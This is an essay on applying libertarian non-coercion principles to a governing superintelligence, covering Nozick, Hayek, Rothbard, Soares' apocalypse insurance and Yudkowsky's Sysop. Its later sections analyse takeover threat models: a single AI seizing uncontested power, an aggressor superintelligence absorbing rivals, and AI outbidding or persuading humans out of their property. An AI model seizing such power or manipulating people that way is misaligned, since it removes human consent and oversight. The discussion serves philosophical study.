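# Libertarian and non-coercion principles for a governing superintelligence

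## What coercion is, and what a rule against it forbids

Libertarianism is a family of political views that put individual freedom above other political values and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Libertarianism*, see coercion as its opposite. Its best-known rule forbids starting the use of force, threats or fraud against anyone else. Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested giving that rule, and little else, to a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. They imagine it having enough power to enforce rules on everyone and no rival able to stop it. This report calls such a system a governor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the broader term "singleton" for any world order with a single decision-maker at the top, which could also be a human world government. The idea of a governor is appealing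 because police and courts mostly act after the harm is done, whereas a governor might prevent every assault and otherwise leave people alone.

A governing superintelligence instructed only to stop assaults would need a definition of assault. A punch qualifies, and so, surely, does a robber's demand for a wallet at gunpoint, although the robber has touched nobody. A surgeon cuts people open with their agreement, but self-binding makes a harder case, as when a patient asks beforehand to be restrained in case he changes his mind. The system must also decide whether it is assault when a factory's smoke settles in the neighbours' lungs, when an employer tells a worker to put in the hours or lose the job, or when a guard drags a homeless man off a lawn that belongs to someone else. In each case the governor either steps in or stands aside, and standing aside is also a ruling. Its definition would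 bind everyone, whereas a human court that gets such a case wrong binds one country for a while.

A rule against coercion protects negative liberty, the absence of interference by others. A climber stuck on a ledge has few options, but nobody has taken away his negative liberty. (Some philosophers also want non-domination, the absence of anyone with uncontrolled power to interfere.) Coercion and loss of liberty usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Robert Nozick, gives two of his examples. A man who does not know that the police will catch and punish him if he robs a bank is unfree to rob it, yet nobody has coerced him. Someone who successfully bluffs with a threat coerces his victim, even though the victim was free to refuse. A governor that silently jammed every gun would resemble the bank example, because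 it would remove a liberty without threatening anyone.

### Force, threats and offers

Coercion here means getting someone to act, or stopping them, by force or by a threat to make them worse off than some baseline. Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes these two forms as physical coercion, which moves or confines a body, and volitional coercion, which arranges someone's situation so that he must do a certain thing to avoid harm.

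The economist Friedrich Hayek started from a broader definition in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), where he wrote that coercion occurs when one person's actions serve another's will and purpose. Taken alone, this definition covers far too much. In *Hamowy’s Critique of Hayek’s Concept of Freedom*, Hamowy imagined a host who will invite a guest to a party only if he washes all the silver and china used there. The guest cares enormously about social prestige, and Hamowy argued that the bargain is coercive under Hayek's definition. Hayek (1981), in *Hayek’s Response to Hamowy’s Critique*, a reissue of his original reply, answered that he had meant something narrower. The coercer's action must also leave the other person in a position that person considers worse than if the coercer had not acted. By this test, the host does not coerce the guest, because the conditional invitation adds an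 option without removing any.

Nozick's article "Coercion" (1969) turned the same idea into a list of conditions, and most later philosophers have worked from it. In the simplified form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy’s *Coercion*, P coerces Q out of doing A when all of these hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from choosing A.
2. P communicates something to Q.
3. The message is that, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive to Q than refraining.
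4. Q finds the message credible.
5. Q refrains from A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Nozick added a condition to exclude cases like that of a bored listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you speak another word. You may well stop talking, but continuing would have left you unheard rather than worse off, and Nozick does not count the listener as coercing you.

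Nozick's list has two gaps when used as a specification for a governor. It covers only pressure on the will, so it doesn't count direct physical force as coercion, whether a man knocks another down and holds him there or a governor pins an attacker to the wall. It also requires the coercion to succeed, so a robber whose victim ignores the threat has only attempted it. Nozick had reason to set both cases aside because he was interested in coerced choices, but an enforcer has to deal with them first. Scott Anderson's *Coercion as enforcement* argues that the older approach, which looks at the coercer's ability to inhibit action through force, violence and threats based on them, is in several ways more fundamental than the approach through pressure on the will. For policing assaults, this seems right. But the rule must also cover threats, which brings back Nozick's problem of distinguishing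 them from offers, since the same sentence can be either depending on what one compares it with.

### The drowning man's house

A boat owner proposes to rescue a drowning man if he signs over his house. The proposal is a threat if the option the man likes less, here refusing and drowning, would leave him worse off than the baseline, which is the situation the proposal is compared against. Otherwise it is an offer, even if a greedy one.

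Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer then depends on the baseline, which can be defined in several ways. A statistical baseline is what normally happens, while a moral baseline is what ought to happen. A second handout titled *Coercion* (2026) reports that Harry Frankfurt objected to the statistical kind because a merchant who raises his prices makes customers worse off than before, yet is only making a poorer offer. He preferred a "subtraction baseline", which is what remains when the proposer's contribution is taken away.

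| Baseline | What the man could otherwise expect | "Your house, or I leave you" |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical, where boats routinely rescue swimmers | Free rescue | Threat |
| Statistical, where strangers sail past | Drowning | Offer |
| Subtraction of the boat owner | Drowning | Offer |
| Moral, with a duty of easy rescue | Free rescue | Threat |
| Moral, with no such duty | Drowning | Offer |

Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) is the standard modern treatment, used a version of the rescue case in which the rescuer charges $10,000. The handout *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026) works through this version. The rescuer's proposal is an offer under the statistical test, but it is a threat under the moral test if the rescuer has a duty to help. The last row of the table matters most to libertarians, many of whom recognise no enforceable duty to rescue. According to the Stanford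 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, if refusing an easy rescue violates no right, the rescuer can demand an exorbitant payment without threatening or coercing anyone.

A governor must decide whether the boat owner is threatening the man or making him an offer. If it is a threat, the governor must protect the man and void the transfer of his house. If it is an offer, the governor must enforce the bargain, and evict the man by force if he changes his mind after the rescue.

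When the statistical and moral baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers. His example is a slave owner who beats his slave regularly and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave performs some task. Compared with what usually happens, this is a kindness. But the slave prefers the moral baseline, in which nobody beats him, and by that standard the owner is threatening him, which is surely the right answer. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to settle every case. The problem is that people can prefer almost anything. Most customers would prefer free electricity, and against that baseline a utility that cuts off non-payers would be coercing them.

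Hayek himself took cases like the drowning one seriously. He thought that someone who controls the only water in an oasis, or the only doctor able to perform an urgent operation, can coerce by naming unusual terms, even though he takes nothing from anybody. He reasoned that people regard these services as "rights to be counted upon", so refusing to provide them harms people who were relying on them. A critic writing for the Mises Institute, a libertarian research organisation, argues that this is an error because the owner of the spring has only declined to make an exchange. The two sides agree on the physical facts but disagree about what the owner owes people who need the water.

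### Rights inside the definition

Wertheimer built that conclusion into his account. On his view, a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, often by violating his rights, and if he has no reasonable choice but to give in. Kiener calls accounts of this type moralised. They work well in ordinary cases. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" counts as coercion, and "Do your job or I will fire you" does not. They work less well when a police officer tells a gunman, "Drop the gun or I will shoot". The threat is legitimate, so a moralised account implies that the officer is not coercing the gunman, which sounds odd.

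The more serious difficulty here is circularity. A moralised account defines coercion as a violation of rights, so it needs a separate account of which rights people have. *Why Libertarians Believe There is Only One Right*, an essay by the philosopher Roderick Long for the Center for a Stateless Society, argues that there is fundamentally one right, the right not to suffer aggression, and that every other right is an application of it. But if "aggression" is also read in the moralised way, coercing someone means violating his rights, and his rights are rights against coercion. The governor therefore cannot use these definitions to decide whether the drowning man has a claim to the boat.

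There are two ways to avoid this problem, and both have drawbacks. One is to take the rights from a separate theory of who owns what and who owes what to whom. The rule against coercion is then no longer the one main rule, because it only requires people to respect those rights, and the outcome of each case depends on what the rights are. The other is to define coercion without moral terms. Zimmerman, in Kiener's survey, uses only the statistical baseline; Serena Olsaretti asks whether a threat would leave someone unacceptably badly off by an objective list of needs. On such accounts the officer does coerce the gunman, and a governor coerces whenever it makes an assailant back down. The governor's instruction would need an exception for defence, and to apply it the governor would have to know who started the conflict. That is usually clear in a fistfight, but in a dispute over a lawn it depends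 on who owns the lawn.

### The non-aggression principle

Libertarians usually state their rule as the non-aggression principle. In Murray Rothbard's 1963 version, no one may threaten or commit violence against another person or his property, and violence is permissible only against someone who has committed it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a similar limit on enforcement, allowing coercion only in defense or to rectify an error. Supporters agree that the principle forbids assault and theft, but they disagree about fraud, risk and how far property rights extend.

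Fraud is a difficult case for the non-aggression principle because a lie uses no force. Rothbard's solution is to treat a contract as a conditional transfer of ownership. George H. Smith, in *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle*, explains it with a jeweller who takes $1,000 for a diamond ring that he does not have. The customer gave up the money only on condition of receiving the ring. Without the ring, the money still belongs to the customer, and a jeweller who keeps it is forcibly withholding someone else's property. The principle therefore relies heavily on a theory of property, which is needed to establish that the money is still the customer's.

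Pollution and risk raise a question of degree. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski points out that smoke drifting onto a neighbour's land invades his property, so a strict reading of the principle would prohibit driving and lighting fires. Nearly everything people do also puts strangers at some risk, and Zwolinski thinks an absolute ban must either permit all risks until someone gets hurt or permit none. David Friedman, himself a libertarian, argues that shining a torch at a neighbour's house hardly counts as aggression, while aiming a gigawatt laser at it certainly does. Both send photons across the boundary, and the permitted number cannot be deduced from the principle.

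Libertarians have answered in different ways. A writer for the Mises Institute replies that convention may draw such lines, and that a concept need not be all-or-nothing just because nature doesn't fix its boundaries. That is a reasonable answer for a village with settled habits, but a governor of the whole world would have to choose among conflicting conventions, and its choice would bind people who never shared them. *The Non-Aggression Principle (i.e., Respecting Liberty) is Necessary and Sufficient for Libertarianism* instead counts imposed risk as aggression in proportion to its size, measured very roughly by the payment the victim would want for accepting it. It argues that forbidding a risky activity also involves aggression, so the best policy is the one that keeps the total low. This gives the governor something to calculate, but it replaces a ban on aggression with a goal of limiting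 the amount.

### Whose lawn

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher at Oxford, attacked the assumption that private property and freedom from interference belong together. If I pitch a tent on your lawn, you can call the police, who will remove me by force. Other people have then stopped me from doing what I was trying to do, so by the plain definition of negative liberty I am less free. Your ownership consists largely in the power to have this done. Private property therefore distributes both freedom and unfreedom, because it lets owners use things and subjects everyone else to interference if they try to use them. A person without money faces such interference everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* lists Cohen's 1995 book among three highly critical books on Nozick, and two papers by Eric Mack as the systematic response.

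The most common libertarian reply is that I had no right to be on the lawn, so the police took no freedom from me. On this view, freedom is being free to do what one has a right to do. Cohen answered that if freedom just means the enjoyment of one's rights, nobody can justify private property by saying that it protects freedom, because the definition of freedom already assumes property rights.

A reply that seems stronger admits that enforcing property rights interferes with people, but holds that every alternative does too. If the lawn belonged to everybody, somebody would have to stop me from fencing it off. Two people cannot use the same square metre for incompatible purposes, and any rule that settles who may use it will thwart one of them. Libertarians then argue for their own allocation on further grounds, such as self-ownership and the claims of whoever first put a thing to use. This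 reply still accepts Cohen's description of what property does. The same Mises Institute writer who defends convention also concedes to Zwolinski that the principle does not determine what property rights people have. A governor would therefore need a register of titles before it could identify a trespass. Someone would have to decide what goes into the register, including how to treat land that the present owner's great-grandfather stole.

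### A limit on action, or a total to bring down

Even with the definition and the register settled, the instruction can take two forms. It can be a side constraint, which limits what the governor itself may do, or a goal, which requires the governor to minimise coercion by anyone. Nozick drew this distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and called the second form a "utilitarianism of rights". In his example, punishing an innocent man would appease a mob and prevent a rampage. Someone who wants to minimise violations has a reason to punish him, while someone under a side constraint must not do so, even though more people will suffer.

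A governor whose goal is to minimize the total number of coercive acts would use force against innocent people whenever that prevented more coercion than it involved. Suppose it correctly predicts that a harmless man's speech on Saturday will provoke a riot with five assaults. Locking him in his house for the day is one act of coercion and prevents five, so the governor would do it. For the same reason, it would impose curfews, search people constantly and detain people who have done nothing yet, wherever its forecasts were good enough. If every act counts equally, the goal could even justify sedating everybody once to prevent all the coercion they would otherwise commit. A designer can rule out the most absurd results by weighting violations by their gravity, but minimizing a weighted total still permits a great deal of force against innocent people.

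Hayek was a minimiser and accepted part of this. "To prevent people from coercing others is to coerce them", he wrote, so coercion can be reduced but not eliminated, and he allowed that conscription might be necessary to prevent the worse coercion of a foreign invader. He also saw the danger that, if the test for using force is whether it prevents worse force, everyone depends on the opinion of whoever applies the test. He therefore wanted government to coerce only under general abstract rules, announced in advance and equally applicable to all. He conceded that such rules could still oppress a dissenting group, for instance in religious observance, so he required that they also serve the general purpose of preventing worse coercion. A governing superintelligence would apply that test itself, and nobody could overrule it.

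A side constraint avoids the locked door, but it has its own problems. Zwolinski asks whether it would be wrong to levy a very small tax on billionaires to pay for vaccines that saved tens of thousands of poor children, even granting that taxation is aggression. Under an absolute constraint, it would be. The constraint is also insufficient by itself, because a machine that does nothing would satisfy it. The designers have to add a duty to repel aggressors, which the governor must carry out under uncertainty. A man in a crowd reaches into his coat, and the governor puts the chance of a knife at sixty per cent. If it seizes him and he was reaching for his phone, it has initiated force against an innocent person. If it waits for certainty, it will sometimes act only after he has stabbed someone. Choosing a threshold means deciding how many innocent people the governor may seize for each stabbing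 it prevents.

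## Nozick's dominant protection agency: can one enforcer arise without coercing anyone?

A governor that its designers simply switched on would hold power over people who never agreed to it. Anarchist libertarians had already made the same complaint about ordinary states. A state claims the sole right to decide who may use force within its borders, and it punishes anyone who uses force without permission. But if I may recover my stolen bicycle, or hire someone to recover it, a state that punishes me for doing so uses force against someone who did nothing wrong. Roy Childs, one of these anarchists, argued in a 1969 open letter to the novelist Ayn Rand that a government that exists only to protect rights faces a dilemma when a rival protection business opens. It must either suppress the rival, which would make it the first to use force, or give up its monopoly and cease to be a government.

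Nozick (1974) spends the first third of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* arguing that a single enforcer could arise in a society with no state, by steps that violate nobody's rights and without anyone intending the result. This enforcer is the "minimal state", which only protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. The governor would have nearly the same job, so if the argument works, it could hold uncontested power without breaking the non-coercion rule.

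### From neighbours' pacts to one agency

Nozick begins with John Locke's state of nature, where people have rights but no government. Each person may defend himself, punish those who wrong him and demand compensation from them. But people judge their own cases badly, feuds drag on, and a weak victim cannot punish a strong offender. Neighbours therefore agree to defend one another. This leaves everyone always on call, and a paranoid member can summon the rest whenever he feels wronged. So the associations adopt procedures for finding out who is right, and businesses take over the work, selling protection policies at different prices. To avoid being drawn into its clients' feuds, an agency refuses to protect a client who retaliates without its permission. Up to this point, Nozick assumes that people may transfer their own rights of enforcement to an agent. The agency has no rights beyond those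 its clients give it.

If Ann's agency concludes that Bob robbed her and Bob's agency concludes that he is innocent, the two agencies may fight. Nozick thinks only three outcomes are worth considering. One agency may regularly win, and the loser's clients then move to the winner. Each may win close to its own headquarters, so that people move house or change agency until every area has only one. Or the two may be evenly matched and agree to obey a common judge to avoid endless costly battles. Nozick counts even this as "one unified federal judicial system". In all three cases, almost everyone in an area ends up under a single system.

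This step assumes that the value of protection depends on how strong an agency is compared with its rivals. Unlike the second-best loaf of bread, which still feeds you, the second-best bodyguard may be useless if your enemy has hired the best one. As clients leave the weaker agency, its policies become worth less to those who stay, so they leave too. Nozick compares the process to the origin of money, in which each trader accepts the goods that are easiest to exchange again, and a currency emerges that nobody designed. He calls accounts of this kind "invisible-hand explanations", after Adam Smith.

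The dominant agency is still not a state, because some people, whom Nozick calls independents, have not joined and enforce their own rights, and because the agency protects only those who pay. He therefore adds two more stages. The first, an "ultraminimal state", has a monopoly on force, apart from immediate self-defence, but protects only paying customers. The second, the minimal state, protects everyone. In *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, a later summary of the argument, Nozick claimed that the legitimate steps lead to "at least an ultra-minimal state".

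### What to do about risky acts

Suppose an independent believes that one of the agency's clients stole his horse, and he comes to punish the client. He may be right, but if he relied on a hunch or a dream, he could kill an innocent man before anyone finds out. Nozick holds that people have procedural rights, including a right to have their guilt settled by "the least dangerous of the known procedures". The agency may enforce that right for its clients by announcing that it will punish anyone who uses a procedure on them that it considers unreliable or unfair. This ban creates the ultraminimal state.

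In principle, everyone, including the independents, has the same right to resist unreliable punishment. But only the agency is strong enough to act on its own judgment in every case, and it will not let anyone resist procedures that it considers sound. Nozick calls this a de facto monopoly because the agency claims no special right and is unique only in its power.

To justify the ban, he needs an account of when people may forbid an act that might harm somebody and might not. He first considers allowing any act at all, provided that the person who does it compensates the victims. Nozick pictures rights as a boundary around each person, and he defines full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had crossed the boundary. The difficulty is that offenders sometimes escape. Let G be an offender's gain and p the chance of catching him. If caught, he must pay compensation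 C and the expense E of finding and trying him, and he suffers distress D. Crossing the boundary pays whenever

p × (C + D + E) < (1 − p) × G.

Suppose an offender stands to gain $1,000, has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, and would face total costs of $4,000 if caught. He expects to lose $400 and gain $900, so deterring him would require a total above $9,000. Anything beyond the original $4,000 is a penalty, and a system that adds penalties is forbidding the act rather than merely charging for it.

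The policy would fail even with perfect detection. If anyone could break another person's arm by paying a fee, even people whose arms were never broken would live in fear, and nobody would compensate them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes on Nozick raise the question of whether there is any right against fear. The policy also sets an unfair price. A man willing to pay a million dollars for a garden could seize it and pay only the least its owner would have accepted, keeping the whole benefit of the exchange for himself.

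The opposite policy, a ban on every act that might cross someone's boundary without prior consent, faces Zwolinski's objection about smoke and driving. Nozick did not find a principled level at which a risk becomes too great, and he admitted that finding one was hard for anyone who starts from natural rights.

His solution is the compensation principle. People may forbid an activity because it is too dangerous, but they must compensate for the disadvantage they impose on someone who might never have harmed anybody. In his example, others may keep a driver with epilepsy off the road, but they owe him something towards the extra cost of taking taxis.

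This is less than the driver could demand if the others had to buy his agreement. Nozick justifies the lower price by distinguishing productive exchanges from unproductive ones. A productive exchange leaves me better off than if the seller did not exist, as when I buy bread from a baker. Paying a man merely to stop endangering me is unproductive, because I would have been just as safe if he did not exist. Nozick concludes that such a man is entitled to compensation for his disadvantage but cannot hold out for the highest price.

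In the last step, the agency owes the independents compensation because it has stopped them from punishing its clients by their own methods, which leaves them exposed to those clients. The cheapest compensation it can provide is protection in their disputes with its clients. It may charge the independents what they would have spent on protecting themselves, and it covers the rest from its paying clients' fees. Nozick sees this as settling a debt, although it looks like taxing some people to help others. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes say that Cohen was mistaken in thinking that Nozick's minimal state levies taxes. Nothing compels a dominant agency to pay the compensation, so the step also depends on Nozick's assumption that its managers will generally do what they morally ought to do.

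### The anarchists answer

Rothbard (1977), in *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, objected first that no actual state began this way. Wherever the facts are available, he wrote, states began in violence and conquest, and he quoted Thomas Paine's view that the first king was probably "the principal ruffian of some restless gang". This does not refute Nozick's claim that a state could arise without violating rights, but it does limit what that claim can justify. If I stole my watch, it is not mine just because I could have bought it honestly. Rothbard concluded that Nozick ought to call for the abolition of every existing state and then wait to see whether the invisible hand produced a new one. Similarly, an imaginary history of free contracts would not justify a governor that a company or an army had installed.

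Rothbard also doubted that one agency would dominate. He expected agencies to agree on arbitrators in advance, because fighting is expensive and drives customers away. The United States had more than 23,000 professional arbitrators when he wrote, with no sign of a monopoly. Merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne could choose among competing courts, and in Ireland, by his account, rival schools of jurists coexisted for a thousand years. He objected that Nozick creates a monopoly by definition when he treats a network of agreements as a single system. Childs (1977), in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, compared this to grouping all farmers together and saying they have a monopoly on food.

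Cofone (2013), in *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo*, defends Nozick against Childs by treating security as a public good, one that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A patrolled street, for example, is safer for everyone who walks down it. This helps explain why the market for protection might not work like the market for bread, but it doesn't settle whether one agency would become dominant. Rothbard's examples don't settle that either, since American arbitrators can rely on state courts to enforce their awards.

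Rothbard argued that the ban on risky enforcement itself breaks the non-coercion rule. In his view, nobody may use force on a person who is not engaged in an overt act of aggression, so stopping someone because he might punish wrongly is coercion in advance. He thought that a state allowed to act on risk would have no natural limit. It could lock up everyone in whichever group commits the most crime until they had grown older, and compensate them with good food and job training. It could prohibit alcohol and hand out free grape juice as compensation. He also pointed out that the independents may regard the agency as dangerous. A monopolist that judges complaints against itself is surely a risk, and on Nozick's premises they have as much right to suppress it as it has to suppress them.

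Rothbard's own rule has a drawback that he hardly discusses. Suppose a man who decides guilt by coin toss is walking towards his neighbour's house with a rope. The rule would force a bystander to wait, unless walking there with a rope already counts as an overt act. If it does, Rothbard has let some judgement of risk back in. His complaint about scope is harder to answer. If two independents take a quarrel to an arbitrator they both trust, they endanger none of the agency's clients. Nozick's reasoning lets the agency police only the procedures that people use on its clients, but his definition of the ultraminimal state gives it a monopoly over nearly all force, and the agency has no evident right to the rest of that monopoly.

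The argument from compensation is weaker. According to Childs, we can know that someone has received enough only if he accepts the payment in a free exchange or, after being wronged, freely agrees that the matter is settled. The minimal state permits neither, because it imposes the ban and the payment together. If an independent had already refused everything the agency would offer for his cooperation, there is no reason to think the same offer compensates him after the ban. The payment also consists of the state's own protection, which he may not want, and Rothbard asks why it isn't cash. Rothbard adds that a single committed anarchist, so distressed by the state's creation that no amount could make up for it, would defeat the claim that the process harms nobody.

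In Nozick's defence, no workable rule about risk can give a veto to whoever claims the most distress, and courts estimate losses every day without asking victims to name their price. But under this defence the agency still decides what its victims' losses are worth. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), which finds that his argument fails at every step, attributes much of the failure to a restricted conception of natural rights. If the agency may override a right whenever it pays a sum it considers adequate, that right is much weaker than the absolute rights most libertarians start from.

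Childs then argued that an invisible-hand process would also lead from a minimal state back to anarchy. Suppose a new agency copies the state's procedures exactly and even invites state officials to watch its trials. The agency is no riskier than the state, so the state has no grounds for banning it. Other agencies then do the same, and the state loses its monopoly.

### An agency without customers

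A governing superintelligence would not need to win customers, because it would be stronger than everyone else. Nozick's account relies on strength more than its market language suggests. In the first of his three outcomes, clients switch agencies because theirs keeps losing fights, so the stronger agency is dominant before they choose it. The dominant agency's de facto monopoly also depends on power. A superintelligence could have both dominance and a de facto monopoly on its first day, without a contract with anyone.

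Ann's request gives her agency the right to vet the people who want to punish her. Without such a request, the governor has only the rights of a stranger. Those rights may be considerable, since Locke thought that anyone could come to a victim's aid and punish a wrongdoer, and a stranger may surely stop a lynching. But a stranger may not tell two villagers that the elder they have both chosen is too unreliable to hear their dispute. Later in the book, Nozick considers whether punishment might be a right that people hold jointly. The agency with the most clients would then have the best claim to exercise it, and a governor without clients could not make that claim.

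Superior ability would also make the argument from risk alarmingly stronger. Childs's newcomer can escape the ban because it can copy the state's methods. But if the governor judged evidence far more accurately than any jury, no human court could copy its methods, and every human court would be riskier than the best known procedure. By Nozick's standard, the governor could then stop all of them from judging its clients, and if it counted everyone as a client, it could close them entirely. It would owe protection in return, but it would have provided that anyway. People would also have to take its word that its verdicts were better, since any body able to check them would be a competing court.

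In Nozick's anarchy, clients can leave a bad agency as long as there are others to join. Childs pointed out that they have little protection once the last rival is gone, because the minimal state is still a private company, with no constitution, vote or separation of powers. Its customers have only their contracts, which the company alone interprets in a dispute. A governing superintelligence built by a company would fit this description, except that most people would not have contracts. Some recent proposals would keep several AI enforcers in competition to avoid this outcome.

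Bader argues in *De facto monopolies and the justification of the state* that Nozick's account allows for a state that justifiably claims a monopoly on coercion, even though it has no authority and its citizens have no obligation to obey it. In his view, such authority and obligation would require consent. By this reasoning, a governor might be right to stop a vigilante, and the vigilante might be wrong to resist, but nobody would have a duty to do something merely because the governor ordered it. That would justify some of what the governor does, but it would not show that its rule began without coercion.

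### Payment before the risk

Someone would first have to build the governing superintelligence, and some researchers think that doing so could kill everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, has applied strict libertarian premises to that risk under the name "apocalypse insurance". He starts with a neighbour whose factory fills the air with lead dust. A libertarian can demand that the factory pay for the damage and still believe in free markets. If the possible damage exceeds what the owner could ever pay, he should carry insurance. Otherwise he keeps the profits when things go well and leaves other people with the losses when they don't, which Soares regards as a form of theft.

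Ordinary insurance cannot cover the end of the world. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer would sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares therefore wants developers to pay everyone they endanger before taking the risk, as a trade in which each person accepts a small chance of death in return for money. He thinks the same principle applies to aircraft, whose operators might owe a tiny sum to the people living under their routes.

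Soares did not work out a bill. As an illustration, if each life is valued at $10 million, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. A 1 per cent risk of killing everyone would then cost $800 trillion, or $100,000 per person. No company could pay that, because it is several times the world's annual economic output. A one-in-a-million risk would cost $80 billion, or $10 per person, which a large company might be able to pay. The bill depends almost entirely on the estimate of the risk, which Soares concedes would be difficult to make. He suggests that large prediction markets, in which people bet real money on outcomes, might supply one.

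Even $800 trillion may be too little. Figures such as $10 million generally come from the small extra payments people accept for small dangers, and someone who would take $10 for a one-in-a-million risk might refuse $100,000 for a one-in-a-hundred risk. Soares would tie the premium to the value of humanity's whole future, and he leaves open how to count people who will never exist if the project goes wrong. A more basic problem is consent. If the payment is the price of a trade, anyone may turn it down, and one refusal among 8 billion people would stop the project. If developers may proceed after paying a reasonable sum, they are relying on something like Nozick's compensation principle, and Childs's complaint about payments that nobody can refuse applies to them too.

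Soares considers letting developers pay with a share of the wealth their systems will create. He doubts that this wealth is theirs to promise, especially if a more careful group would have created it a little later. He would like people to enforce the scheme without violence, by refusing to trade with developers who don't pay. But he does not think the world can organise that, and he advocates a shutdown of AI development enforced by states, as a last resort.

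In the discussion that followed, one critic doubted that libertarian premises could deal with the danger at all. He imagined AI systems that never attack anyone but gradually become better than people at every job, outbid them for land and energy, and leave them with nothing. He argued that a strict libertarian has to call this fair competition and treat the losers as the aggressors if they band together to demand payment. A defender replied that the remedy is to give every living person a share of property rights to the entire universe now, so that people who could no longer earn a wage could live on the rent.

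The critic expected them to lose their shares anyway, because an AI far cleverer than its owners could talk them into selling, much as a loan shark exploits people who don't understand money. The defender answered that the law could treat persuasion that powerful as a kind of theft, like mind control. He admitted that the line between such persuasion and ordinary salesmanship would be blurry, and said he was only claiming that the system was possible in principle.

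## The Sysop Scenario: a superintelligence that only prevents people from harming one another

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) imagined a superintelligence that would run all the matter in the solar system much as an operating system runs a computer. He called it the Sysop, after the system operators who ran early online bulletin boards. It would help people do whatever they liked and step in only when someone tried to harm someone else. The proposal already included dividing the universe among everyone alive. Yudkowsky worked at the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He used "Friendly" to mean an AI whose actions benefit people and don't harm them.

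Nozick's agency gains its position client by client, but the Sysop would arrive much faster. In Yudkowsky's account, a Friendly AI becomes superintelligent, develops nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom), turns itself into the Sysop and sweeps the Earth with tiny machines. It then lets each person choose between staying on the old Earth and "uploading" (moving one's mind onto a computer), with a share of the solar system to live on, but nobody gets to choose whether there should be a Sysop.

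### An operating system for matter

Yudkowsky described the Sysop as "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." It would grant any request that didn't break its citizenship rules, including a person's request to become superintelligent. His examples of requests it would refuse were killing someone else, using more than one's share of the solar system's resources, and uploading or upgrading someone against their will.

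A man who hated interference might never notice the Sysop. He could do anything with the matter he controlled unless it would harm others. If he tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error, as if from a computer program, and the laser would not form. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he used it to show that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

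The Sysop takes away a liberty here without threatening anyone, as would a governor that silently jammed every gun. Control over matter would also make it easier to deal with the man reaching into his coat, who may or may not be about to attack. The Sysop could let him draw a knife and stop the blade just short of the victim's skin, so it would rarely have to seize anyone on a guess. But this works only for harms that are visible and can be stopped at the last moment, which excludes a slow poison or a program that contains a suffering mind.

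Minds inside computers would be citizens too. In March 2001, on a futurist mailing list, Justin Corwin asked about a game-theory experiment in which he would simulate some roughly human-level minds, let most of them get hurt, and then reclaim the matter, killing them all. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked Corwin how he would like to discover that he was himself a modelled mind in someone's imagination, and so had no rights. Corwin would have to run a simulation too coarse to contain any citizens. A rule requiring people to leave one another alone therefore restricts what someone may compute on his own hardware, and to enforce it the Sysop must know which programs are people.

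Robert Bradbury proposed a harder case, in which he manufactures a conscious companion who will take herself apart after 24 hours and who has a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky answered, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure". He allowed that it might be acceptable if a real woman had come to accept such a fate without coercion or false beliefs, and Bradbury used a copy of her. A planted memory is surely not consent, but the copy is harder to judge, because the original woman agreed and the copy dies. Yudkowsky thought the issue was how far one expects the Sysop to decide such matters correctly. That leaves a lot to the judgement of a Sysop whose whole rule is supposed to be that nobody may harm others without their consent.

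### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky argued for a single authority by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most people have become software. They live in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that hold trillions of minds or more. The polises are independent and at peace. He objected that Egan never explains why they are at peace, when a single aggressor could start a war even if everyone were free, immortal and rich.

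Suppose each new superintelligence founds its own polis, so that everyone can live under whatever idea of the good they prefer. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades eventually appears. Most of the new superintelligences are good and a few are "evil solipsists", but eventually one is an "evil aggressor". It ends the game by swallowing everyone in the solar system who isn't behind the defences of an existing superintelligence.

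If each new superintelligence has an independent chance p of being an aggressor, the chance that none of n superintelligences is an aggressor is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 superintelligences and less than 1 per cent after 500. This result assumes that new superintelligences keep appearing and that p doesn't fall. Either assumption could be false. A newcomer needs matter, and once the older polises own all of it, they could inspect the newcomer's design before handing any over. Builders may also learn from earlier attempts. If p began at 1 per cent and halved with each new superintelligence, the chance of ever getting an aggressor would stay below 2 per cent.

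Creating a Sysop is also a gamble. Taking a 1 per cent risk once is far safer than taking it 500 times, but the result of that one gamble would determine what happens to everybody, and a mistake in the Sysop's design would be as bad as malice.

The argument also depends on attack being stronger than defence, so that one aggressor can overcome the rest. Yudkowsky pointed out that weapons had outpaced shields during the twentieth century, and that no shield of the time could survive a direct hit by a nuclear weapon. He left open whether this would remain true at the limit of possible technology, writing that "It could go either way."

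His own story suggests that defence may win at least some of the time. The aggressor takes everyone except those whom an existing superintelligence protects, so the established polises survive. An aggressor that started late and with little matter could defeat them too only if attack had a large enough advantage over defence to overcome older, larger opponents who could unite against it.

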